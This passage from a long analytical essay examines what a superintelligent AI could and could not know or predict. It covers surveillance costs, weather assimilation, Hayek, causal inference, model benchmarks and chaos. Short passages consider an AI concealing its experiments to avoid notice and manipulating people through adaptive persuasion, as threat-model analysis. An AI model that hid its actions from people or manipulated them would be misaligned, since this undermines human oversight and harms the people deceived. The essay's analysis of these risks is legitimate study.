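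This pays for a single reading by a weak model. If the model also writes a summary one twentieth as long as the original, the bill rises by a quarter, because GPT-6 Luna's output costs five times as much as its input. If it rereads each person's previous week every day to find connections between conversations, reading costs eight times as much. A stronger model costs much more, but it would need to read only the passages the cheap one selected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 nano*, the page for another cheap model, lists a top usage limit of 180 million tokens a minute. Between 520 and 640 customers using their full allowance could together process words as fast as humanity speaks them.

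The estimate also assumes that the speech is already text, and transcribing speech costs far more than reading the transcript. At 150 words a minute, 13,000 words take about 87 minutes to say. The table gives the daily cost for everyone at list prices, for 13,000 to 16,000 words per person.

| Task | List price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text with GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million tokens | $14–17 million |
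| Read it with DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 per million tokens | $30–37 million |
| Read it with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship | $10 per million tokens | $1.4–1.7 billion |
| Transcribe recordings with OpenAI's cheapest transcription model | $0.003 per minute | $2.1–2.6 billion |
| Transcribe speech live with OpenAI's models | $0.017 per minute | $12–15 billion |

A buyer on this scale would presumably negotiate a lower price or run its own models. Some models can also process audio directly, without a transcript. Google charges 30 cents per million tokens for audio input to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same as for text. If a second of speech takes 25 tokens, the rate at which Google counts another model's spoken output, listening to everyone would cost between $300 million and $400 million a day at that price.

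Obtaining the audio is even harder, because most speech isn't recorded. Giving every person a $20 recorder would cost $160 billion for the devices alone, as much as 29 years of reading at $15 million a day, and many people would refuse to wear one. Many already carry a phone with a microphone, but using it without their consent would require breaking into billions of devices or forcing the companies that make them to cooperate.

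Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a sufficiently powerful AI could likely compromise any computer system in the world and then "read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications". He thinks it could do the same with in-person conversations only "if recording devices can be built or commandeered". Some recording would not require breaking into devices. Amodei points out that the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution, but that the labour of sorting through the recordings has made this impractical until now. AI removes that obstacle, which would be useful to a repressive government, but microphones would still be needed. Amodei's claim about computer systems is also a forecast about an AI that does not yet exist.

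### Weather forecasting as a working example

Weather forecasters have come closer than anyone to observing a large part of the world as events happen. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives hundreds of millions of measurements a day from satellites, aircraft, balloons, ships, buoys and ground stations. Some of these measurements are wrong, and large regions of the upper air have few direct readings, so ECMWF combines the measurements with its previous forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere. This procedure is called data assimilation.

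For a single temperature, the procedure is a weighted average. Suppose the last forecast said it would be 12 degrees now, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 15, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each number by one over the square of its error:

(12/2² + 15/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 18/1.25 = 14.4 degrees

This estimate is typically off by about 0.9 degrees, less than either of the original errors. So even a mediocre forecast makes the estimate from a good thermometer more accurate, and it also provides an estimate where there is no thermometer.

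The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates the state of the whole atmosphere by searching for the one that best fits both the previous forecast and all the measurements from a period of several hours. Satellites measure radiation rather than temperature, so the software calculates the radiation each candidate state would have sent to the satellite and compares it with the reading. The laws of physics link conditions at different places and times, so a measurement over the Atlantic can correct the estimate for air that no instrument has sampled.

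In February 2025 ECMWF began running an AI forecasting model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. AIFS learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20 percent more accurate than the physics-based model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. GenCast, a model Google DeepMind described in December 2024, takes eight minutes on one specialised chip to produce a 15-day forecast. It did better than ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 measures.

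These gains came almost entirely from better prediction (step 3 of the argument) rather than better observation. AIFS starts from the estimate produced by ECMWF's existing assimilation system, which relies on a network of instruments that governments spent decades building. The network supports a new global forecast every six hours. The AI produces the forecast much faster, but it cannot make a satellite pass overhead sooner. Newer systems forecast directly from raw measurements, but they also need the instruments.

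The weather is also unusually easy to study. Governments share their measurements, and forecasters don't have to contend with deception. They can check every prediction within days and have decades of records to train on. Even so, better instruments could not extend the forecasts indefinitely. An AI trying to follow an economy or a war would have few of these advantages.

### Hayek and the knowledge that nobody writes down

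The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could ever observe an economy in full, because the information needed to direct production is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which lorries will travel half empty this week, and a warehouse manager knows what surplus stock she could release if a delivery failed. Hayek was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had claimed that a central planning board with enough information could direct production efficiently.

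Such facts would often be out of date by the time they reached a central office. Other knowledge is never written down, because people cannot put everything they know into words. A baker may feel that the dough is ready without being able to say how. According to Hayek, knowledge of this kind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", as quoted by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) in an article reprinted by Khaleej Times. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) distinguishes a planner's problem of collecting the knowledge from the problem of then reacting before circumstances change again.

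Hayek thought prices solve this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on the other side of the world use less tin without having heard of the mine.

In Lange's proposal, as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes it, a board would set prices by trial and error, revising them when shortages or surpluses appeared. The board could raise the price of tin without knowing why it had run short. Feedback would make up for poor observation, but the board could respond only after the shortage had happened.

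Faster computers alone do not answer Hayek's objection about knowledge. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, says even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue. But it calls the knowledge objection "still very valid", since a planner would not know what to compute.

*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) gives Hayek's position mathematical support. It compares markets, in which people exchange messages back and forth, with a planner who receives one message from each person, all at the same time, and then decides. In some situations, people need to send exponentially less information if they can go back and forth. For example, suppose a buyer needs one part out of a million and a supplier knows the price of each. If both have to report at once, the supplier must list a million prices, because he doesn't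 know which part she needs. If the buyer goes first, she can identify the part with 20 binary digits, and he answers with one price. This result is a serious problem for a planner who collects reports once, but much less of one for an AI that could hold a conversation with every buyer and supplier and ask only for what it needed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI undermines Hayek's premise more directly. They imagine a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Joint direction by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. Working without headquarters, she could realise only a fraction α of what the same effort would be worth in partnership with it. They show that central ownership produces more whenever

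λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 1.6. The condition applies only if headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it can't, the better choice in the model is to leave the cafés with the managers, who then have more reason to learn what their neighbourhood likes to eat.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make this local knowledge transferable. Software can already digitise old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person could list. They suggest that Walmart's analysts, using detailed till data, may now know more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper would. But till data covers only what the shop put on sale. Even the customer may not know whether she would prefer a flavour she has never been offered, and the only way to find out is to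 offer it.

Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could move power in the opposite direction. A café chain's headquarters has its own unwritten knowledge of areas such as marketing and supply chains, and a café owner with a capable AI might no longer need it. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies. Acemoglu sees a different problem for Hayek's side, because a few large companies may come to control the information that markets were supposed to keep dispersed.

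The evidence so far does not settle whether AI could run an economy better than markets do. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares the two approaches in a simulation, but includes the caveat that its experiment does not yet test them on the same discovery problem, which is the part Hayek cared about most.

But steering events is often easier than planning an economy. Hayek's planner fails if it allocates goods worse than the market would. A system trying to corner one metal or win one election can ignore most of what the baker and the shipper know. It can also read prices like everyone else, and so benefit from knowledge it never collected. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be nearly omniscient, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would know more than its opponents.

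### Delay, deception and being watched

Some data arrives too late to be useful even when a system has full access to it. Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree every ten minutes, and its thermostat receives readings that are half an hour old. By the time the thermostat receives a reading of 20 degrees, the room has reached 23. A more advanced thermostat could allow for the lag by predicting the current temperature, but its estimate would be wrong whenever someone had opened a window since the reading was taken. Economic statistics arrive even later. In the United States, the first official estimate of a quarter's output normally appears about a month after the quarter ends.

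AI systems add delays of their own. GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was trained only on events up to August 2025, so it has to look up anything more recent. OpenAI's half-price service would cut the cost of reading humanity's conversations to about 7 or 8 million dollars a day, but OpenAI describes it as running tasks over 24 hours. Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he says the physical world's response time may limit it.

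Deception is harder to correct for than delay, because the deceiver chooses the errors. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais. More listening posts would only have picked up more of the false traffic. In the dam example, an alarm raised the probability of a flood from 0.2 to 0.69. If the operator learns that a prankster sets off the alarm on half of all days, whether or not a flood is coming, the same alarm raises the probability only to 0.30.

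A system with many independent sources is harder to fool. Someone who wants to fake a busy factory has to produce lorries that show up in satellite images, electricity use that shows up in grid data and wages that show up in bank records, and all of these have to agree. This favours an AI that can compare all its sources with each other. But its opponents may have AI too, which could easily generate a thousand consistent documents.

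People also change what they do when they think someone is watching. Drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up afterward. In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of the US government's online surveillance. An analyst using page views to measure public interest in terrorism would have seen a decline, although people may have been just as curious but more afraid to look.

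Secret observation avoids this problem only until the observer acts on what it learns. During the Second World War, British codebreakers could read messages giving the routes of enemy supply ships. The Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy before attacking it, so that the crews would blame the plane and their commanders would not change the codes.

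## Could it work out causes from the data it gathers?

Suppose an island has one ferry and one power station, and a system on the mainland has complete and accurate records of both. The system is meant to reduce power cuts on the island. The records show a power cut on 74 percent of the days when the ferry company cancels its sailing, but on only 26 percent of the days when the ferry sails. So the system makes the company sail every day. Power cuts still happen on half of all days, as they did before.

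The real cause was the weather, which the system had no record of. Half of all days are stormy. The company cancels the ferry on 90 percent of stormy days and 10 percent of calm ones, and the power fails on 80 percent of stormy days and 20 percent of calm ones. Cancellations and power failures vary together, though neither affects the other, because the storm is a confounder, a common cause of both.

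Out of 1,000 days, the company cancels the ferry on 450 stormy days and 50 calm ones. The power fails on 360 of those stormy days and 10 of the calm ones, or 74 percent of the days when the ferry is canceled. The ferry sails on the other 50 stormy days and 450 calm ones. The power fails on 40 of those stormy days and 90 of the calm ones, or 26 percent of the days when the ferry sails. If somebody forces the company to sail every day, or to cancel every day, the power still fails on 400 stormy days and 100 calm ones, or 50 percent of all days.

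More records of the same kind would not have helped. The figure of 74 percent has a typical error of about 6 percentage points after 100 days and about 0.06 after a million days. The estimate becomes more precise, but 74 is the correct answer to a different question. An islander can use the ferry's departure board to decide whether to buy candles, but the correlation doesn't help anyone trying to prevent the power cuts.

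### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. The first, association, includes how likely a power cut is on a day when the company cancels. This probability is written P(Y | X), and on the island it is 0.74. The second is intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it. It includes how likely a power cut is if somebody forces the company to cancel, which is written P(Y | do(X)) and is 0.50. The third, the counterfactual, includes whether the power would have stayed on yesterday if the ferry had sailed, when in fact the company cancelled and the power failed.

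A system that chooses between actions needs answers at the second level. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a medical example of how first-level answers can mislead. In an imaginary population, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Of the patients who take it, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. An official who relied on these numbers and made everyone take the drug would reduce overall survival from 44 percent to 25 percent.

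One third-level answer in the example is that, among untreated patients who survived, about nine in ten would have died if they had taken the drug. No experiment can measure this directly, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate it from the full list of mechanisms, which they know only because they invented the population.

In real life the mechanisms are usually unknown, and the same records fit several accounts of them. The island's records fit at least these three equally well:

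| What links the ferry and the power | Power cuts if somebody makes the ferry sail every day | Cancellations if somebody keeps the power on every day |
|---|---|---|
| Storms stop the ferry and damage the power lines | 50% | 50% |
| The ferry brings fuel for the power station | 26% | 50% |
| Power cuts put out the harbour lights, so the company cancels | 50% | 26% |

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is normal for structural causal models, which list the variables in a system and give a function that computes each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. For almost every such model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

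Observations alone never settle what an intervention would do. If the variables in a model depend on each other, another model in which a single hidden factor drives them all can always produce the same observations. Experiments can settle what would have happened under different circumstances, but only in a few cases. If a lamp always copies its switch, for example, experiments show what would have happened had the switch been off. Usually they can't settle such questions. If half the patients in a trial survive whether or not they are treated, the treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of them and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

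The theorem also applies to a superintelligence. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of computing time or lower-level data makes up for the missing information. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar result by a different mathematical route. It finds that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a negligibly small set of models. Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but the reasoner has to supplement the observations with either an assumption about the mechanisms or data from a higher level.

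### Four ways to find the cause

One way is to measure the confounder. If the system obtains weather records, it can compare stormy days with stormy days and calm days with calm days. On stormy days the power fails 80 percent of the time whether or not the ferry sails, and on calm days 20 percent. It then averages these rates by how common each kind of weather is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

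The sum is over the kinds of weather, z. The misleading 74 percent came from giving storms a weight of 0.9, the fraction of cancellation days that are stormy.

This calculation needs accurate measurements of the right variables. If the weather log is wrong on a random 10 percent of days, the adjusted figures are about 65 percent for days with cancellations and 35 percent for days without, so 29 of the original 48 percentage points of false effect remain. A system also can't simply adjust for everything it can measure. Suppose hotel guests complain only when the ferry doesn't sail or the power fails. Among days with complaints, any day when the ferry sailed must have had a power cut, so adjusting for complaints makes sailings and power cuts look related even if they aren't.

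An AI that monitored as much of the world as some proponents expect would be more likely than a human analyst to have data on confounders such as the weather. But it could not establish from the data alone that its list of confounders was complete.

It could also look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the confounder changes the suspected cause. If the ferry's crew goes on strike for a month, the cancellations no longer depend on the weather. If cancellations cause the power failures, the power should still fail on half the days. In 1854 the physician John Snow used a natural experiment to study cholera in London. Two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses, but only one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The death rate was more than eight times as high in houses supplied by the other company. A system that monitored thousands of towns would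 find far more natural experiments than any researcher, but it would still have to judge whether each one was unrelated to other things that affected the outcome.

Prior knowledge can help too. An engineer who knows that the power station burns gas from a pipeline can rule out the fuel explanation without any statistics. When such knowledge is drawn as a diagram of causes, the rules of Pearl's "do-calculus" can often show whether observations are enough to calculate an effect. Language models start with a great deal of prior knowledge because they train on text that includes the results of other people's experiments. That knowledge is less useful for questions that nobody has studied.

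Finally, the system can run its own experiment. If it tosses a coin each morning to decide whether the ferry sails, storms no longer influence the sailings. Any difference in power cuts between days with and without a sailing must then come from the ferry or from chance. The system doesn't have to identify the confounders, which is why medical regulators rely on randomised trials.

The power to act improves understanding because it lets a system run its own tests. A system that controls the ferry can change one thing separately from the rest tomorrow, whereas an observer has to wait for such a change to happen. The system can also test anything else it gains control of, so its influence and knowledge can grow together.

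### What experiments cost

Researchers often want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. By that standard, about four weeks of coin tosses would be enough to detect an effect as large as the island's apparent one of 48 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 78,000 days, or 215 years. Thinking faster would not shorten this, because the island has only one ferry and so allows only one toss a day.

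A system can run an experiment quickly when it has many similar cases to test at once. An internet company with millions of users can show half of them a different page and see the effect by evening. But there is only one world economy, and a war can't be rerun to see what a different strategy would have done. Zhu notes that real environments may not offer trials that are easy to run and can be reset, which makes learning by trial and error much harder than in a computer game.

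Experiments also draw attention. The islanders would notice if a ferry stayed in harbour on a calm morning, and ask who had given the order. A system could try to hide its tests by making only small changes, but these usually have small effects, and an effect one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many trials to detect. To stay unnoticed, a system may therefore have to learn slowly or rely on natural experiments.

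### Could a fast enough mind do without experiments?

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much a fast mind could learn from a little data. Humanity represents an AI, and the aliens who contact it represent the people who built the AI. Astronomers see stars brighten or dim one after another, about once a second, and realise that someone is sending a message. After six weeks they have about 4 million binary digits, which form a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. Humanity, which has an average IQ of 140 in the story, spends the time working out that the first picture shows objects in five-dimensional space. It eventually learns the aliens' physics, gains access to their internet and tricks one of them into building tiny machines for it. By then, only three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking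 to humanity.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He acknowledges that data limits what anyone can learn, since one binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks human scientists come nowhere near this limit.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, an essay by a computational physicist, argues that too many theories fit the same video frames of a falling apple. The apple may be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because of an invisible property like electric charge. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as anything in the picture. The video even seems to contradict Newton's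 theory, because two apples fall side by side without moving toward each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The physicist Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind to measure such a force. After the first twenty frames, another frame of the same video adds little.

The essay's author also reveals that its two example pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made without using either theory of gravity. One commenter replied that real apples and grass depend on chemistry, so a superintelligence could ask which simple laws of physics allow such things to exist. Another argued that general relativity only seems more complicated than Newton's theory because of how people learn physics. Both replies are about which theory a mind should favour before it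 has decisive evidence, and neither provides that evidence.

Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, and he may well be right. Coming up with the right idea is a large part of science, and a faster mind would do it sooner. But it could not choose between ideas that predict the same observations. In his story, the humans have to drop one of the two leading theories after the second picture and make major revisions to the other after the third, and they learn a great deal by reading about the senders' experiments. The story makes a better case for a superintelligence needing fewer experiments than for it needing none.

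No experiment has tested the webcam claim. In *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong discussion, participants debated whether a program that had found physical laws in records of motion was evidence for the claim. Yudkowsky himself described the program as "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and said it was not evidence.

### Why a robust agent has to know causes

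A system that learns which actions work, but not why, may steer well while conditions stay the same, but it could go wrong when they change. For example, a forecaster on the island might see the ferry but not the weather. She gives a 74 percent chance of a power cut when the company cancels the ferry and 26 percent when it sails, and her forecasts are accurate. Then the company buys a ship that sails in any weather. She now says 26 percent every day, although the power still fails on half of all days. If she had known that storms caused both the cancellations and the power cuts, she would have realised that a sailing no longer meant calm weather, and said 50 percent.

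Richens and Everitt (2024) formalize and prove this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent's regret, δ, is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own. If an agent knows what has changed in its environment and keeps its regret low after every change in a large set, including interventions on all the variables, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the network of causes behind the outcomes it cares about. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be lost. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has what it needs to choose well after such changes.

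Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. She can't experiment on them to see what has changed, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do the same.

Unlike the later theorem by Richens and colleagues, this one recovers the direction of cause and effect. Its proof covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as a diagnosis. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to decisions that do, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper on that case. A real agent copes with only some changes in its environment, so it may have only part of the causal model.

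The theorem also doesn't show how an agent could acquire the model. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data don't determine the causes, no agent can learn them from those data, however strong its incentive. But a system that steers large-scale events can't avoid the problem, because its own actions change the conditions under which it learned.

### What tests of language models have found

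Language models can answer many causal questions from memory. A model that says smoking causes cancer may be repeating what it has read, and researchers have tried several ways to rule this out. Some questions in CLadder, a public set of causal puzzles, use invented words, so a model can't have read the answer elsewhere. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses CLadder's generator to produce new questions that no model has seen. *METER* (2026) removes questions that models can answer without reading the accompanying text, though some memorised ones may remain. It finds that irrelevant details easily mislead models and that models often depart from the text on harder questions. Wrong answers can also be misleading, because a model may represent the direction of a cause internally and still get the yes-or-no question wrong, according to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026).

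A stricter kind of test uses a newly invented causal system each time and lets the model experiment on it. In *CausaLab*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the model works in a simulated laboratory, where it sees measurements of some crystals and can adjust the properties of one of them. It has to predict the frequency of another crystal that obeys the same hidden equations, and state which properties affect which. The researchers score this map of causes from 0 to 1, combining the share of its links that are real with the share of real links it includes.

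With six variables and observations alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92 percent of cases, but its maps scored only 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80 percent and its map score rose to 0.80. Accurate prediction was therefore weak evidence that the model had understood the system. Yang and colleagues also found that models often stopped too early, leaving about half of their experiments unused. Requiring the smaller GPT-5-mini to check its theory against its own data before answering raised its success rate on a simpler version of the task from 48 to 60 percent.

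Another test gave even weaker results. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) used a similar score in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*. A standard statistical algorithm reached 42.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 31.7, random guessing reached 23.6 and GPT-5.4 reached 22.9. Deb and colleagues describe these results as an audit of the benchmark, partly because random guessing does so well on it, and they plan to recalibrate it.

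The largest of these tests, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), ran 3,802 trials with 13 models, including newer ones. In each trial, a model has a budget to buy observations or more expensive experiments, and it has to find which variables directly affect an outcome. The variables' names are random strings, so memorised facts don't help.

Liu and colleagues traced 94.5 percent of the errors to how models gathered evidence and few to how they interpreted it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received results from well-controlled experiments, which changed one variable and held the others fixed, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. It did so in 9 of 15 cases when the other variables changed too. When it designed its own experiments, it rarely held the other variables fixed. In one study, a budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17 to 78 percent, mostly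 because the model could test more variables. It ran hardly any controlled experiments.

The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. It ran controlled experiments unprompted and found exactly the right causes in 100 percent of its trials in one comparison. Two other models that also ran them unprompted scored 60 and 53 percent. Three weaker models began to run controlled experiments after receiving a written five-step procedure, and then scored 87, 73 and 40 percent. These tasks do not require superhuman ability, however, since a fixed statistical procedure with the standard budget found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials.

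The model can see all the variables in *Causal Discovery Bench*, even those it can't change, so Astra's perfect score is no evidence that it would have suspected a storm from the island's records alone. Some trials in *CausaLab* do include a hidden disturbance, and GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 48 percent to between 26 and 40 percent when the disturbance affected the frequency itself.

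## Which outcomes stay unpredictable at any level of intelligence?

A system can know every cause of an event and still be unable to forecast it. A pinball follows simple rules. It rolls in a straight line until it hits something, then bounces off at the angle at which it arrived. Yet nobody can predict where the ball will be after a few seconds of bouncing, and there are good reasons to think a superintelligence couldn't either.

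The difficulty is chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in what one knows about the present grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Most everyday errors do not behave like this. If a timetable is a minute out about when a train leaves, it will probably be about a minute out when the train arrives. In a chaotic system, by contrast,

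error after time t ≈ initial error × e<sup>λt</sup>

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size one can accept, which happens at

t ≈ ln(acceptable error / initial error) / λ

This time is roughly the prediction horizon, beyond which a forecast is no better than historical averages. Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, each tenfold improvement in precision adds only the same fixed amount of time. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* uses this to answer Laplace. Even if exact knowledge of the present would make the future exactly predictable, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system does not allow even approximate predictions for long.

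### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyzed the pinball case for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He imagines a flat, frictionless board with three disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. The disk is curved, so they strike it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave on paths that spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

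2L/R × d = (2 × 5)/2 × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom (about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres) has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre may miss it.

With a camera a thousand times less precise, we could forecast about eight bounces, so the thousandfold improvement adds only ln(1,000)/ln(5), or about four bounces. We can't forecast much further, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. A faster computer wouldn't help either, since the calculation is school geometry. A full quantum calculation would give only the probability of finding the ball in each part of the machine.

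Heninger's wider argument is about headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because people can already play it perfectly, while chess has plenty. Forecasting a pinball's thirteenth bounce also has no headroom because it is impossible for everyone, but a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at forecasting the eighth bounce.

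### Does the weather have a fixed horizon?

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the pinball. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small swirls of air inside the clouds double faster still. These errors spread to larger scales, so the smaller the things a forecaster measures, the faster the remaining errors grow.

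Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that, with perfect observations, the model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes one source of error, but the errors that remain grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. Continuing forever gives

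7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

On these assumptions, the tenth halving would add only about ten minutes. In pinball, each thousandfold improvement adds about four more bounces, up to the limit set by quantum uncertainty. In Palmer's example, the gains shrink toward zero.

Nobody has proved that the real equations of fluid motion have this property. Palmer links the question to one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But simulations give broadly similar limits. In one, reducing initial errors to a tenth of today's level extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

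Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from 732 starting times in 2020. After each run, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and ran it again. After many rounds, the error at ten days was 86 percent smaller on average. A subset of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over longer periods, met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33.

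Vonich and Hakim found these starting conditions with hindsight, and they say nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

Palmer also cautions that an AI model may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. When two researchers shrank the initial errors a thousandfold, the errors grew back rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, which would be surprising if errors in small swirls quickly ruined forecasts of larger patterns. If they are right, large weather patterns may be predictable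 for closer to four weeks than two. That would still be far too short to forecast a storm on a particular day next year.

### Is a person as unpredictable as a pinball?

*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reviews experiments that have found chaos in many parts of the nervous system. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In another experiment, researchers flashed light at human and salamander retinas. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded to each flash in the same way. Above nine, the pattern repeated only every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, the response became chaotic.

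The evidence for chaos is weaker in the brain as a whole. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. For healthy brains, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* also finds the strongest evidence in single cells. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) suggests that chaos may even help the brain calculate probabilities, but this hypothesis comes from a computational analysis, not from measurements of brains.

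In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson conjecture that the brain sometimes amplifies uncertainty all the way from atoms to behaviour. If so, even the best possible copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second. A superintelligence could not then practise a conversation on the copy to find out what to say to make the real person obey. They infer that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers on AI assume.

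Nobody has shown that this chain from atoms to behaviour exists. If some level in between is not chaotic, errors from smaller scales average out there and don't affect behaviour. Much of what people do is also easy to predict, such as whether a commuter will go to work tomorrow.

Manipulating someone does not require a copy of their brain, either. A fraudster who phones pensioners and claims to be from their bank doesn't know what their neurons will do, but he knows that some people will believe him, and he adjusts his story to their replies. Heninger and Johnson suggest studying the most effective brainwashing that people have done to each other, but had not yet done so themselves. Their argument counts against manipulation by a single perfectly chosen sentence, but has little bearing on persistent persuasion that adapts to the listener's responses.

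### What no device can know about itself

Some limits would remain even without chaos. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) treats anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls as a device that receives a question and gives a yes-or-no answer. He proves that every such device has some question it cannot reliably answer.

For example, suppose someone asks the device, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both answers are wrong, because answering yes says the answer will be no, and answering no says it won't be. The proof does not depend on how fast the device computes or on the laws of physics. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first can't answer correctly doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device, and there is a question that it can't answer correctly either.

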